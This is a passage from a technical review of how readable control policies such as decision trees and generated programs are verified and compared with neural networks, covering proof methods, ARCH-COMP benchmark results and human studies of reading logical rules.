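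| Cart-pole | 5 | All four variables within 0.05 of zero, plus faster rotation (up to 0.2) with the cart at rest in the centre | Unlimited | The pole stays within 0.06 radians of vertical |
| Acrobot (two linked rods) | 7 and 9 | One point and one square 0.001 radians wide, at rest | 500 decisions | The free end swings up to a given height |
| Mountain car | 9 | Positions from −0.505 to −0.445, at rest | 200 decisions | The car reaches the top, after 132 decisions at most |

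The researchers fitted the quadrotor's tree to only 500 recorded decisions of a neural network, very few for a state described by six numbers. The proof still covers every state the drone can reach from the stated starting states, including states unlike any in the records.

However, the starting sets are small. The mountain-car set covers 30% of the positions from which the standard problem starts, and the acrobot set is close to a single point. Like the VIPER proofs, these proofs cover rare runs, but only from ordinary starting states, so none of them applies to a pole that a gust has pushed to 10 degrees. Schilling and colleagues also tried to verify a harder version of cart-pole, in which the pole starts out hanging down, but could not.

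Only the cart-pole proof holds for unlimited time. It could leave out the cart's position and speed because neither affects the tree's decisions or how the pole moves.

In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues remove the time limit in another way. They group the states into clusters and check which clusters the system can move between. They apply this method to tree ensembles, which are much harder to read than a single tree.

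### Heating and cooling of buildings

An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, used decision trees to control heating and cooling in simulated buildings. Each tree takes the room temperature, four weather measurements and the number of occupants as input, and outputs new thermostat settings every 15 minutes. The tree for Pittsburgh has 1,199 nodes and the one for Tucson has 3,291, which makes both far too large to count as readable policies.

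The specification requires the thermostat setting to be below the room temperature if the room is too warm, and above it if the room is too cold. It also requires a comfortable room to stay comfortable.

The first two parts concern single decisions, so the researchers could check them leaf by leaf. Every leaf of the Pittsburgh tree passed. In the Tucson tree, 88 of 1,646 leaves broke the rule for cold rooms, and the program changed their settings to the middle of the comfort range. The guarantee holds in any weather, including weather nobody has recorded. It only ensures that the thermostat pushes the temperature in the right direction, so a system with a heater too weak for a cold night would still satisfy it.

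The third part depends on how the building responds. An and colleagues estimated it by sampling conditions close to the historical records and predicting the next temperature with a model learned from the same records. The room stayed comfortable in 94.6% of samples for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson. These percentages are for single 15-minute steps, so a whole day without a violation is less likely. The property that matters most to the occupants has therefore only been estimated, and both the samples and the model are least informative about unusual weather.

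*Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) presents a compact tree that controls how parts of a power grid are connected, and describes it as a candidate controller without safety certification. In one scenario, the grid had an overload spike under the tree's control, possibly because the tree does not distinguish finely enough between similar states. The paper recommends hard limits on the tree's actions and a fallback to conservative operation.

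### Training on counterexamples

König and colleagues use failed proofs to improve the policy. They could not prove six high-scoring cart-pole trees safe for 200 steps, or four seconds. Three of the trees came from VIPER and three from the direct training method of Marton and colleagues, and each balanced the pole for an average of at least 490 out of 500 steps. They did prove all six safe for the first ten steps, the same number the original VIPER proof covered.

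At least two of the six trees do fail. For one of them, König and colleagues simulated 100 million random starts and found 12 that led to a failure within 200 steps. An evaluation with 1,000 runs would almost certainly miss these. The other four may be safe, since the verifier can raise false alarms or run out of memory before finishing.

The VESPA method alternates between verification and training. The verifier records which actions led to each box of states that violates the specification. VESPA then takes the violating part of the box and runs the equations backwards through the last ten recorded actions to find a region of states a fifth of a second before the failure. Training starts from this earlier region because the pole can no longer recover once the violation occurs.

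In the next round of training, half the runs start in such regions, divided equally among them regardless of size. The other half start normally, so that the tree doesn't lose its ability to handle ordinary states. After 100,000 training steps, the verifier checks the new tree, and VESPA keeps it only if the proof reaches at least as far as before.

Over 48 runs on cart-pole, the mean number of verified steps rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, or from about 1.3 to 1.9 seconds. When König and colleagues ran the same loop with ordinary starts only, it reached at least 85.2 steps but took ten rounds to get as far as VESPA got in two. Much of the gain therefore came from further training combined with keeping the tree that verified best, and the counterexamples mainly sped up progress. The final difference could be larger, because the verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs but only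 26 of the others.

This memory limit is also why no cart-pole tree has a proof for all 200 steps. The verifier has to store more and more boxes as the tree's thresholds split them. König and colleagues left 13 further sets of trees out of the experiment because the verifier ran out of memory before finding any violation to train on.

The proofs got longer, but the average score fell from 496 to 423. The score counts the steps before a failure, up to 500, so the trees now fail earlier on average. The median was still 492, so most trees changed little and a few got much worse. A tree can become provably safer for its first two seconds but less reliable afterwards. The researchers suspect that this is because the new training runs stopped at step 200.

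VESPA did better on mountain car, which has two state variables instead of four. Here "safe" means the car reaches the goal within 200 steps from every standard starting position. None of the 12 original trees passed, and on average the proof succeeded for 55.7% of the starting range. VESPA produced a tree with a complete proof in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 of 60 for the loop with ordinary starts. The average score rose from 84 to 92.

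False alarms were rare on mountain car, where simulation found a failing run in 98.6% of the small starting intervals that had no proof. The verifier rounds every bound outwards, so its proofs allow for the computer's rounding errors.

Such a proof can succeed even when the policy isn't readable. In *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, Gross (2026) had language models write the weights of small neural networks directly. The environments were Markov decision processes, which specify the probability of each next state after each action. A program called a model checker then calculated exactly how likely the closed loop was to meet its specification. In all 18 runs, the network achieved the best possible probability. The check was possible because the environments were completely specified and the model checker could work through them.

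### Generated programs for rolling steel

Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, verified short programs, instead of trees, for rolling a hot steel slab down to a target thickness in several passes. Before each pass, the program chooses how much thickness to take off, how long to wait and how fast to roll. A language model wrote the programs in Python and revised them using detailed feedback from a physics simulator. The best program scored 55.5 on the scenarios used in the search, compared with 41.0 for a simple hand-written one.

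The researchers used an SMT solver to prove three safety properties for all 174 programs they examined: a program never makes the slab thinner than the target, removes more than the mill's limit in one pass, or requests a negative reduction. The proofs cover single decisions for all inputs within stated ranges, such as target thicknesses from 5 to 15 mm.

The proofs depend very little on the programs. Before each pass, the simulator lists the permitted reductions, excluding any that would break the three properties. The solver proves that every reduction on this list is safe. The researchers ran the programs on 207 test inputs to check whether they choose from the list, and the simulator enforces the list in any case. A program that always requested a reduction of zero would also have all three properties.

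This matters because the best program can get stuck. The part of it that chooses the reduction works roughly like this:

```
remaining = thickness − target
if remaining ≤ largest permitted reduction:
    take off all that remains
else:
    take off a fixed fraction of the thickness
```

In one run with a target of 2 mm, the slab reached a thickness of 5.400015 mm, with 3.400015 mm left to remove. Permitted reductions come in steps of 0.1 mm, and the largest was 3.4 mm. The first condition therefore failed by 0.000015 mm, and the program took the second branch, which output a reduction of 0.5 mm. The mill does not carry out reductions below 1 mm, so the thickness did not change, and the program repeated the same output until the run ended.

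Siboni and colleagues tested the programs on 42 unfamiliar cases, including thicker slabs, different targets, other equipment limits and combinations of these. The best program got stuck in 5, while the hand-written program completed 40. Simulating each job with four programs and using the one with the best result was more reliable. One group of four failed in a single case, and another completed all 42.

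The count excludes five runs in which a program crashed when it tried to read past the end of a list. The safety proofs didn't rule out such crashes because they apply only to runs that finish normally, and the equipment limit in these runs was outside the proved range.

A target of 2 mm is also outside the proved range, but the same fault occurs inside that range. With a target of 5 mm, the best program requests a 2.0 mm pass when the slab is 7.00 mm thick and a 0.7 mm pass when it is 7.05 mm thick. The mill ignores the second request, but the three safety properties hold in both cases.

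### Errors in the audit tool

The jump between 7.00 and 7.05 mm breaks another requirement on the researchers' list, that a thicker slab should not get a smaller reduction. An early version of their audit tool nevertheless "proved" this requirement for 63 programs, including the best one. The tool translates each program into a formula for the solver, but it couldn't translate the part that looks up permitted reductions, so it kept an earlier value of the variable. For the best program this value was 0, and the solver correctly proved that a constant 0 never gets smaller, but this proof didn't cover the program's actual behaviour.

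After the researchers corrected the tool, it no longer proved this requirement for any of the 174 programs, so only random tests checked it. The tests found violations in 13 programs but missed the violation in the best program.

The check that smaller steel grains lead to longer waiting times compared a fixed formula with itself, so it passed all 174 programs. The corrected version proves the requirement for only 98. The tool also wrongly reported that 22 programs violated safety properties or output limits, because its test inputs didn't match the simulator's.

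In all of these cases, the errors were in the code the researchers had written around the solver for this project, not in the solver. This fits the newsletter Computer Things, which describes bugs in the prover as much rarer than any other reason verified code fails. The researchers noticed the errors only when they ran the tool on the whole collection of programs.

### Covering every state and covering every property

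A proof can cover every state and still miss a failure, because it checks only the specified properties. Computer Things gives an example from ordinary programming of a function called "inc" that subtracts one from its input. If the specification only requires the function to take an integer and return an integer, the function is provably correct.

The 11 requirements for the steel programs had a gap of this kind. None of them required progress, so a program could get stuck without violating any of the three safety properties. Siboni and colleagues suggest adding a rule that the program must take off at least 1 mm whenever at least 1 mm remains and a 1 mm pass is possible. A requirement to reach the goal within a limited number of steps, like the one for mountain car, would also have exposed the problem.

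They wrote the new rule after seeing the program get stuck in a simulation, so they learned from testing what to prove. They expect their tool could check the rule the same way as the three safety properties. This may be harder than they suggest, because the rule doesn't follow from the list of permitted reductions. The solver would have to account for how each program chooses its reduction, and the tool can't yet translate that part of any of the 174 programs.

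The list also omits the forces on the mill, since all 11 requirements concern the actions the program chooses. In 81 standard cases, the best program exceeded the force or torque limit 13 times, compared with 4 times for the hand-written program. The score penalises this, but a proof about the forces would have to include the physics of rolling.

Verified systems can fail for reasons other than incomplete specifications. *An empirical study on the correctness of formally verified distributed systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) reports 16 bugs in verified software that runs across several computers. Only two were in the specifications, and most came from wrong assumptions about the unverified parts that the software had to work with. For a controller, these parts would be the sensors, the motors and the code that connects them to the policy.

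## Whether readable policies are faster to verify than neural networks

Researchers who favour readable policies often argue that they are much faster to verify than neural networks. The evidence is a handful of timing comparisons, most of which change several things at once. A tree and a network may differ in behaviour, size, the kind of test they apply to the state and the software that checks them. Some of these differences can change the running time tenfold on their own.

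### VIPER's times for trees and networks

*Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* reports the best-known comparison. For five random states in Atari Pong, it timed the calculation of how far the state could be misread before the policy's action changed. With the 769-node VIPER tree, each state took just under 2.9 seconds. With a neural network, Reluplex, a solver built for ReLU networks, took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds for four of the states and hadn't finished the fifth after an hour. The answers for the tree were also more precise, to within 0.00001 instead of 0.1.

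The researchers trained this network separately, on the same seven numbers describing the game that the tree takes as input. The tree imitates a different network, which takes screen images as input, so the tree and this network may act differently in the same state. The calculation also concerns a single decision, so the times don't indicate how long it would take to prove that either policy wins.

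Kohler and colleagues object that the two checks used very different software, so it is hard to conclude anything about the policies themselves. The tree's verification time of 2.9 seconds does depend on the method. The researchers who verified it solved a small optimisation problem for every leaf, although the leaf-by-leaf subtraction described earlier gives the same answer with much less work.

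This objection does not apply to one result from the experiment. The researchers used the same software on the 7,967-node tree produced by the older distillation method, and each state took 36 to 40 seconds to check. This tree is about ten times as large as VIPER's and took about 13 times as long. It also took longer than the network did in the network's easiest state.

The same paper compares two ways of proving stability for cart-pole. Sum-of-squares optimisation took 3.9 seconds. An exhaustive search ran for more than ten minutes and covered a region 10⁻¹⁵ times as large, but the researchers believed it was the only method that also worked for networks. Sum-of-squares optimisation would have worked as well without a tree, because it uses only the linear formula in the leaf around the upright position.

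### Networks of different sizes

Kohler and colleagues avoided the software problem by testing only neural networks, all with the same verifier. They used ReLU networks in four sizes, from 2×2 to 16×16, and generated 500 random queries for each environment. Each query checks whether any state in a given box leads the policy to choose an action from a given set. For a simulated lunar lander, a useful query would be whether the policy ever fires its engine towards the ground when the craft is close to landing. They reported times only for queries where the verifier proved that no such state exists, since this is the result needed to certify safety.

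Verification time fell exponentially as the networks became easier to read, but the researchers measured readability by running time and file size, which mainly reflect network size. The experiment therefore confirms that small networks are faster to check than large ones. It doesn't show whether a readable policy is faster to check than an unreadable one of the same size, and it didn't test any trees. The randomly drawn boxes used as queries also rarely match a real hazard, and Kohler and colleagues describe designing queries that cover all risks as an open problem.

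### The same policy as a network and as a tree

The cleanest comparison keeps the policy's behaviour fixed and changes only how it is written. Chang, Dahlin and colleagues (2023) do this in *Exact and Cost-Effective Automated Transformation of Neural Network Controllers*. They convert a ReLU network into a tree that chooses the same action in every state, then check both versions with the same solver.

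One of their examples is a network with inputs x0 and x1 and a single hidden unit, h = max(x1, 0). It gives its three actions the scores 0.001, 0 and h, and takes the highest. The conversion first splits on whether the hidden unit is on, which depends on whether x1 is above 0. Once that is settled, every score is a linear formula, and the conversion splits again wherever a different action takes the lead. The result is:

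```
if x1 ≤ 0:            action 1
else if x1 ≤ 0.001:   action 1
else:                 action 3
```

For larger networks, the algorithm repeats this for each unit in turn and leaves out every branch that no state can reach.

The gain in speed comes from what the solver no longer has to work out. With u for the chosen action, these are the formulas for one decision:

```
network:  h ≥ x1  and  h ≥ 0  and  (h = 0 or h = x1)
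          and  (u = 3 or h ≤ 0.001)  and  (u = 1 or h > 0.001)

tree:     (u = 3 or x1 ≤ 0.001)  and  (u = 1 or x1 > 0.001)
```

The network's formula has an extra variable and an extra either-or choice for its hidden unit. One network that Chang and colleagues tested has two hidden layers of 32 units, which add 64 such choices to every decision. The conversion works through the possible combinations once, which took under a minute for every controller they tried, and the solver can reuse the result at each step.

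On mountain car, the tree version was up to 21 times faster to verify than the network over 200 steps. On cart-pole, it was up to twice as fast over 25 steps. These figures come from a method that encloses the reachable states in a new box after every step or two. When the researchers instead put the whole run into one formula, even the smallest controllers became too hard to verify over long runs. With a limit of 60,000 seconds (almost 17 hours), they could verify a network with one hidden unit for up to 38 steps of mountain car. They could verify the equivalent tree, which has three leaves and is about as readable as a policy can be, for up to 64 steps. They could not verify any cart-pole controller, in either form, for more than ten steps.

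The smaller gain on cart-pole probably has to do with its four state variables, compared with two for mountain car. For a fixed number of state variables and layers, the converted tree grows only polynomially with layer width, but the exponent increases with the number of state variables. The cart-pole trees did grow faster. In 12 dimensions, a single layer of 64 ReLU units can divide the state space into about 4 trillion regions, so conversion is unlikely to help much with a controller for a full drone model.

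The converted trees are also hard to read. Each test compares a weighted sum of all the state variables with a threshold, so a person has to do several multiplications to get past one node. Chang and colleagues don't intend anyone to read the trees, and propose to keep the network as the controller and use the tree only for the proof.

The speed-up therefore comes from the tree's structure, which makes explicit the regions where the action is constant, and doesn't require the policy to be readable. An engineer who wants faster proofs can convert the network to such a tree without losing performance. Readable trees may have a further advantage because each of their tests involves only one variable and so splits a box exactly into smaller boxes. Testing this would require using the same verifier to compare trees of equal size with and without weighted sums, which none of these experiments did.

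### Tree ensembles

Jain and colleagues provide further evidence that a policy can be fast to verify without being readable. They trained ensembles of up to 30 trees to imitate neural networks. Each tree applied up to 15 tests before reaching a leaf, and a single tree of that depth can have up to 32,768 leaves. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages, storing aircraft parts for a factory and steering a small robot around obstacles.

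The ensembles were nearly always faster to verify than the networks they imitated, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases, the researchers proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, but could not finish checking its network within the 12-hour limit. Except in the aircraft-parts task, the ensembles chose the same action as the networks in almost every state and performed about as well.

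Like the VIPER comparison, this one involves different solvers. The same outer procedure grouped states into clusters for both kinds of policy, but it called a solver specialised for networks when verifying networks and Veritas, a solver specialised for tree ensembles, when verifying ensembles. When Jain and colleagues replaced Veritas with the general-purpose solvers Z3 or Gurobi on the same ensembles, verification took at least ten times as long on everything except the smallest block-stacking tasks. A badly chosen solver could therefore hide much of a tree's speed advantage or make a network appear faster than a tree.

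They also ran nuXmv, a general-purpose verification program, on both kinds of policy. It verified many of the tree ensembles, in some tasks at least as fast as the specialised method. For the networks, its only success was finding unsafe runs in the package-delivery task. Because the software was the same for both, this supports the view that tree structure itself makes verification easier. On the robot task, however, nuXmv ran out of time or memory for both kinds of policy.

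Most of these tasks have whole-number states and simple linear rules for the next state. The robot's sensor readings change in a more complicated way, so the researchers replaced the exact equations with a looser model that allows extra outcomes. The results may not carry over to machines with complicated motion. Jain and colleagues only hypothesize that ensembles give a better trade-off between performance and verifiability, and they limit this hypothesis to problems small enough for a full proof.

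One of the robot's neural policies sometimes drove into a wall, but the ensembles that imitated it turned away at the last step and passed the check. The researchers attribute this to chance, since nothing in the training rewarded the difference.

### Proofs about neural controllers in 2026

Whether a network is too slow to verify also depends on how good the tools have become. The annual ARCH-COMP competition has a category for neural networks in closed loop. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the results of four tools on 12 benchmark problems. For ten of them, at least one tool found a proof or a counterexample. The table gives the fastest time on some of the problems among the tools that model the controller as acting at intervals.

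| Problem | State variables | Decisions | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | Proved | 0.5 seconds |
| Attitude control of a rigid body | 6 | 30 | Proved | 3 seconds |
| Steering a simple car to a target | 4 | 50 | Proved | 7 seconds |
| Quadrotor drone | 12 | 50 | Proved | 33 seconds |
| Airplane | 12 | 20 | Counterexample | 2 seconds |
| Cart-pole | 4 | 500 | Proved for a smaller starting set | 227 seconds |
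| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Unsolved | – |

The quadrotor controller has three hidden layers of 64 units each. The proof covers starting positions and speeds within 0.4 of zero in all directions and shows that the drone settles at a height close to 1. The proof for the 177-node drone tree in the previous section covers six state variables, 30 decisions and a much smaller starting set. The two problems have different equations and specifications, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it shows that neural networks have been verified on systems at least as large as those with readable controllers.

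The cart-pole results are harder to rank. The specification for the network required both the cart and the pole to be within 0.001 of their targets after eight seconds, which is much stricter than the 0.06 radians allowed for the three-leaf tree. One tool proved that the network met this specification after shrinking the starting range of each variable to 40%, which leaves about 2.6% of the original set by volume. But the proof for the tree holds for unlimited time, while all the competition's specifications have a time limit.

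The networks in the competition are still small, with at most a thousand units and five hidden layers. Sasaki and colleagues suspect that cart-pole is difficult because the controller acts so often, and the enclosures can grow each time. They attribute the failure on spacecraft docking to its specification, in which the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. Both difficulties come from the task, so they would probably also affect a tree.

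Progress has slowed. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*, ran five tools on the same 12 problems, and the list of solved problems hardly changed the following year. The main improvement in 2026 came from one team rewriting part of its software, which cut the verification time for a double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14 on the same network and hardware.

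Verification time also depends on how a network is trained. In the navigation problem, a robot has to avoid an obstacle and reach a goal area. The organisers supply two networks of the same size, one trained in the ordinary way and the other trained on sets of slightly different states instead of single points. The tool CORA needed 412 seconds to verify the ordinary network and 2.3 seconds to verify the other, which is about 180 times faster. A second tool was 6 times faster on the specially trained network, and a third could verify only that one. Neither network is readable, but these gains are in the same range as the 21-fold and 2-fold gains from rewriting a network as a tree.

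For rarely seen states, the range of starting states a proof covers matters more than how fast it runs. The quadrotor proof assumes that the drone starts level and without rotation, with all three angles and all three rotation rates exactly zero. It doesn't cover a drone that a gust has already tipped over, and the proofs for trees have a similar gap. Faster verification helps here only if engineers use the saved time to prove safety from wider starting sets.

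### Cheaper proofs about code

Proofs about ordinary programs used to take a lot of expert work. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argued that language models would make them much cheaper. A model can write the proof, and a small checking program rejects any proof that contains an error, so invented steps waste time but can't get a false proof accepted. Kleppmann would even prefer AI-generated code with such a proof to handwritten code.

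This is useful for policies written as programs. For the three-leaf cart-pole tree, a proof could show that the code always returns "left" or "right", never crashes and finishes after at most two comparisons. It could also reveal a case that a reader might overlook. If a faulty sensor sends the value that computers use for an undefined number, both comparisons are false in most programming languages, and the controller pushes right. For longer programs, proofs could rule out crashes such as those in the steel-rolling tests.

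Readable policies have little advantage over neural networks when it comes to easy proofs about code. The code that runs a network is mostly a short loop of multiplications and additions, and the thousands of fitted numbers are data that the loop reads. Proving that the loop never reads outside its memory is hardly more difficult for a large network than for a small one. Such a proof shows that the computer carries out the policy correctly, not that the policy is safe.

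Proving that the pole stays up also requires the equations of motion, the range of sensor errors, the delay between measurement and action, and a definition of falling. Language models can help too, by proposing barrier functions, but the result still depends on whether the equations describe the actual machine.

In the competition's single-pendulum problem, whether the neural network met the specification depended on how often it was assumed to update the torque. The pendulum has to swing into a given range within half a second and stay there until the end of the first second. Three tools modeled the network as choosing a new torque every 0.05 seconds, and proved that it meets the specification. The fourth, immrax, can only model a network that adjusts the torque continuously. Under that assumption, a simulated run from one corner of the starting set reached the range too late. The network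 and the pendulum's equations were the same in both cases, so a proof about the network's code alone would not have revealed the difference.

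## Whether people can find unsafe behaviour by reading a policy

A common argument for readable policies is that an engineer or inspector can find faults by reading them. Researchers seldom test this with people. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) reviewed 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described logical rules for machines as interpretable. None of the papers included a test of whether anyone other than its authors could interpret the rules. Some newer work measures a policy's size instead. For example, *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) counts the leaves of a tree, and acknowledges that user studies are still needed to find out whether such measures match what people understand.

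In some existing experiments, participants work out which action a policy takes in a given state, which is roughly what Lipton means by simulating a model. In others, they judge whether a rule leads to a good outcome in every possible run.

### Working out a single action

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, showed 50 people a decision tree that plays the video game Ms. Pac-Man and asked them which action it would take in each of four game states. The tree's inputs are unnamed numbers that a neural network extracts from the screen. In one question, feature 2 was 6187.522, feature 4 was 765.015 and feature 12 was 6892.513.

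These values appear to belong to a tree from an earlier version of the study, which Qian and Zhao ran with 30 participants in *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025). The tree first tests whether feature 12 is at most 14173.283. It is, so the reader goes left. The reader then compares feature 4 with 2304.729 and feature 2 with 6694.608, goes left both times and reaches action 7. A person can get this right without knowing what the features mean or whether action 7 steers Ms. Pac-Man into a ghost, so even a perfect score would only show that people can compare numbers and follow branches.

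*ReShap* also shows, in a test without participants, that agreement on single actions can reveal little about a whole run. The paper distilled neural networks that land a simulated spacecraft into simpler policies. For one of the weaker networks, a tree chose the same action as the network in 78% of states, and a formula did so in 73%. Yet the tree earned less than half of the network's score, while the formula earned almost twice as much as the network. By the same logic, a reader who predicts most of a policy's actions correctly can still be badly wrong about the landing.

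### Judging every run

Siu and colleagues tested the harder task with 62 adults and a grid version of capture the flag. The blue team must fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red players, who never move. A rule limits the plans the blue team may follow. It is written in signal temporal logic (STL), a notation for stating what must be true at which times. Participants saw the starting positions and a rule, and had to decide whether every permitted plan wins, some permitted plan loses, or no plan can satisfy the rule. Each person judged 30 cases and earned extra money for correct answers.

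On average, participants got 45% right. Half of the rules were valid, so someone who approved every rule without reading it would have scored about 50%.

Participants usually recognised valid rules, but they were wrong more often than right about rules that allowed the blue team to lose. For example, a rule might only require the blue player to reach the flag within 20 steps and be home by step 40. A reader can easily picture a winning run that obeys this rule, but a run straight through a red player obeys it too. Siu and colleagues suspect that many participants stopped checking after they found one winning plan. This error is especially serious for a safety reviewer, because it means approving rules that should be rejected.

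Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those more familiar with formal methods, the mathematical techniques used in verification, tended to score somewhat higher. But the 13 participants who were familiar with these methods were very confident whether or not their answers were correct.

The researchers presented the rules as formulas, indented English text and decision trees. Participants tended to prefer the English, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy. The length of the rule made no significant difference either, although all the rules were short, with 17 to 49 symbols.

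The nodes of these trees held conditions on a whole plan rather than on the current state, so the trees were not policies. A policy without randomness is easier to judge in one respect, because it produces a single run from each starting state, while a rule permits many plans. But a policy's reviewer has to consider many starting states and work out how the machine moves, which a grid with motionless opponents doesn't require. Siu and colleagues decline to apply their figures directly to real-world reviews.

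In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to improve people's judgement by making them work through examples. They had 55 people judge ten rules each for a similar game. One group only gave answers. The other two groups had to draw three winning runs that obeyed a rule before calling it valid, or one losing run that obeyed it before calling it invalid. For one of these two groups, a program also checked that each run obeyed the rule.

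Overall accuracy was 65%, and the three groups did not differ significantly. This isn't clearly better than the 45% in the first experiment, because participants now chose between two answers instead of three, so guessing would get about half right. The comparison between groups is also weak, because they averaged fewer than 20 people each and anyone in the group with automatic checks who gave up on drawing a run got no credit for a correct guess. The exercise itself is limited too, because although one losing run proves that a rule is invalid, three winning runs don't show that it is valid when a run nobody drew could still lose.

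Siu is an author of both studies, and no unrelated group seems to have repeated either. But Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an older experiment by Greenman and colleagues, in which students and researchers trained in a related logic decided whether a single run satisfied a rule. These participants were right more often, but they too had more trouble recognising violations than matches.

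### Noticing an unusual case

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) studied whether people notice when a visible rule gives a bad answer on an unusual input. They ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total and registered their hypotheses in advance. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments using a formula fitted to past sales. Some saw the formula's weights and others saw only its output. The formula used either two facts about the apartment or eight, but the apartments and the predicted prices were the same for everyone.

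The two-fact formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. This works well for ordinary apartments. To test it on unusual ones, the researchers included a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. They had to invent the second because their sales data contained nothing suitable, so it is a good example of a region the data covers poorly. The formula has no term for the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms, so it priced both apartments far too high.

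As expected, people who saw the short formula were best at predicting its output. But in the first two experiments, people who saw the weights corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less than people who saw only the output. For the two-bathroom apartment, whose real price was known, people without any formula made the best estimates, and people who saw the weights made the worst.

The researchers think that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the formula, and seeing the weights no longer did harm. In the fourth, the harm returned, but a message pointing out the unusual combination of rooms largely removed it. Anchoring may also have contributed at first, since people who had just worked out the formula's inflated price may have stayed close to it. Anchoring can't be the whole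 explanation, because the harm still occurred in the fourth experiment, which left out that step.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the formula. The study involved no decision trees and no machine that acts on its own output. No other group seems to have replicated it, although the second and fourth experiments repeated the main finding with new participants. For readable policies, the result is mainly a warning that a supervising operator who can see the rule may be less likely to notice when it was never designed for the current state.

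### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Other researchers have asked people to predict what a policy will do in an unfamiliar setting. In *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples*, Narayan (2025) taught 39 people how two simulated robots choose their paths. Participants watched the robots in sample layouts and then drew the paths they expected in new ones. Some also explained their reasoning, and some had to correct a wrong path, such as one that cuts through mud when the robot would go around it.

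Neither exercise significantly improved predictions, immediately or about a day later, when 30 participants returned. In the first test, people predicted the behaviour of a taxi robot much better than that of a robot that could pick up a skateboard, for which the penalties of the alternatives were closer together. Participants never saw the decision rule, so the study shows only how hard it is to infer a policy from examples.

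In *InterPReT*, Zhu, Oh and Simmons (2026) had 34 people, most with little or no experience of developing AI, teach a policy to drive a simulated racing car. Half only demonstrated the driving, and a neural network learned from their demonstrations. The others also typed instructions, which a language model turned into a short program and summarised in English. Training then fitted the program's weights to their demonstrations.

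On ten unfamiliar tracks, the programs drove faster on average than the networks, but their users did not predict this. When asked how well their policy would do on other tracks, the two groups gave average ratings of 4.5 and 3.9, a difference that could easily be due to chance with 17 people in each group. Zhu and colleagues conclude that users could not identify what made the programs work on new tracks. The summary may have given them little useful information, since it described the program's structure and some constants but not the fitted weights.

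Some users did use the summary well. According to one summary, the car slowed down when a variable called "border" indicated a sharp corner. The user then wrote an instruction to go at full speed when "border" was below 0.4, and the language model added this to the program. This user understood enough from reading to change one part of the rule, which is a smaller task than predicting how the whole policy would perform.

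### What an expert can gain from reading

None of these studies shows that experts can't find faults in a readable policy. No published experiment seems to have tested control engineers or certification reviewers on this task. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods are the closest substitute, but such people mostly write rules and rarely look for faults in them, as Siu and colleagues point out. Siu and colleagues suggest that training in auditing or quality assurance might help more. They also cite earlier research which found that, among readers of another formal notation, years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training.

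There are good reasons to expect some faults to stand out to an expert. Suppose that someone enters the first threshold of the cart-pole tree in degrees, although the sensor reports radians:

```
if angle ≤ −0.8:                  push left
else if angular speed ≤ −0.201:   push left
else:                             push right
```

An angle of −0.8 radians is about 46 degrees to the left, but a run fails at 12 degrees. The first line is therefore dead code, meaning it can never take effect. A reader who knows the units and the limit can see this without running the policy.

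Ordinary tests would also catch this mistake, because the pole would drift to the left and fall within about two seconds. Reading is more useful when the same mistake is in a branch that runs only in a rare gust of wind. Thousands of test runs might never execute that branch, but a reader can see it as easily as any other line.

A reader can also notice a missing condition or a suspicious use of an input. The cart-pole tree, for example, has no test for the end of the track. If the pneumonia model described by Lipton were a short formula, a doctor could see that asthma lowers the predicted risk and ask why. Other faults depend on facts outside the policy. The steel-rolling program that got stuck looks reasonable to a reader who doesn't know that the mill ignores reductions below 1 mm.

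The apartment experiments include a real example of experts using a readable rule in this way. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked at the formula's weights, saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms, and chose their unusual apartments to exploit this. They say that this would have been much harder with a black box. The researchers, who understood how such formulas work and were deliberately looking for a failure, found one using the same weights that distracted participants.

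For a control policy, an expert could do the same with better tools. An expert who notices the missing end-of-track test can use a solver to check whether the cart can leave the track within a given number of steps. The expert can also test the states just on either side of each threshold. In both cases a solver or simulator works out the run, which is the step where most of the participants in the STL experiments went wrong, but neither tool helps with questions the expert doesn't think of.

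Better presentation may make reading easier. In *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications* (2024), 25 people with a background in science or engineering understood robot tasks faster and more accurately when the rules were arranged in a hierarchy. However, the analysis left out respondents with low accuracy, so it gives little evidence about readers who struggle. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), 20 participants answered questions about how several agents coordinate, and their answers were more accurate with an improved summary. Both studies measured understanding, but neither asked participants to find unsafe behaviour.

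Even with automatic verification, someone still has to read the specification carefully and decide whether it is right. Judging STL rules is very close to that job, so the 45% result is at least as worrying for checking specifications as for reading policies. Hurley and colleagues quote the safety researcher Nancy Leveson, who attributes virtually all accidents involving software to unsafe requirements. *ROVER* (2025), which describes a method for checking robots against a regulator's rules, lists human regulators' ambiguous translation of those rules as one of its limitations.

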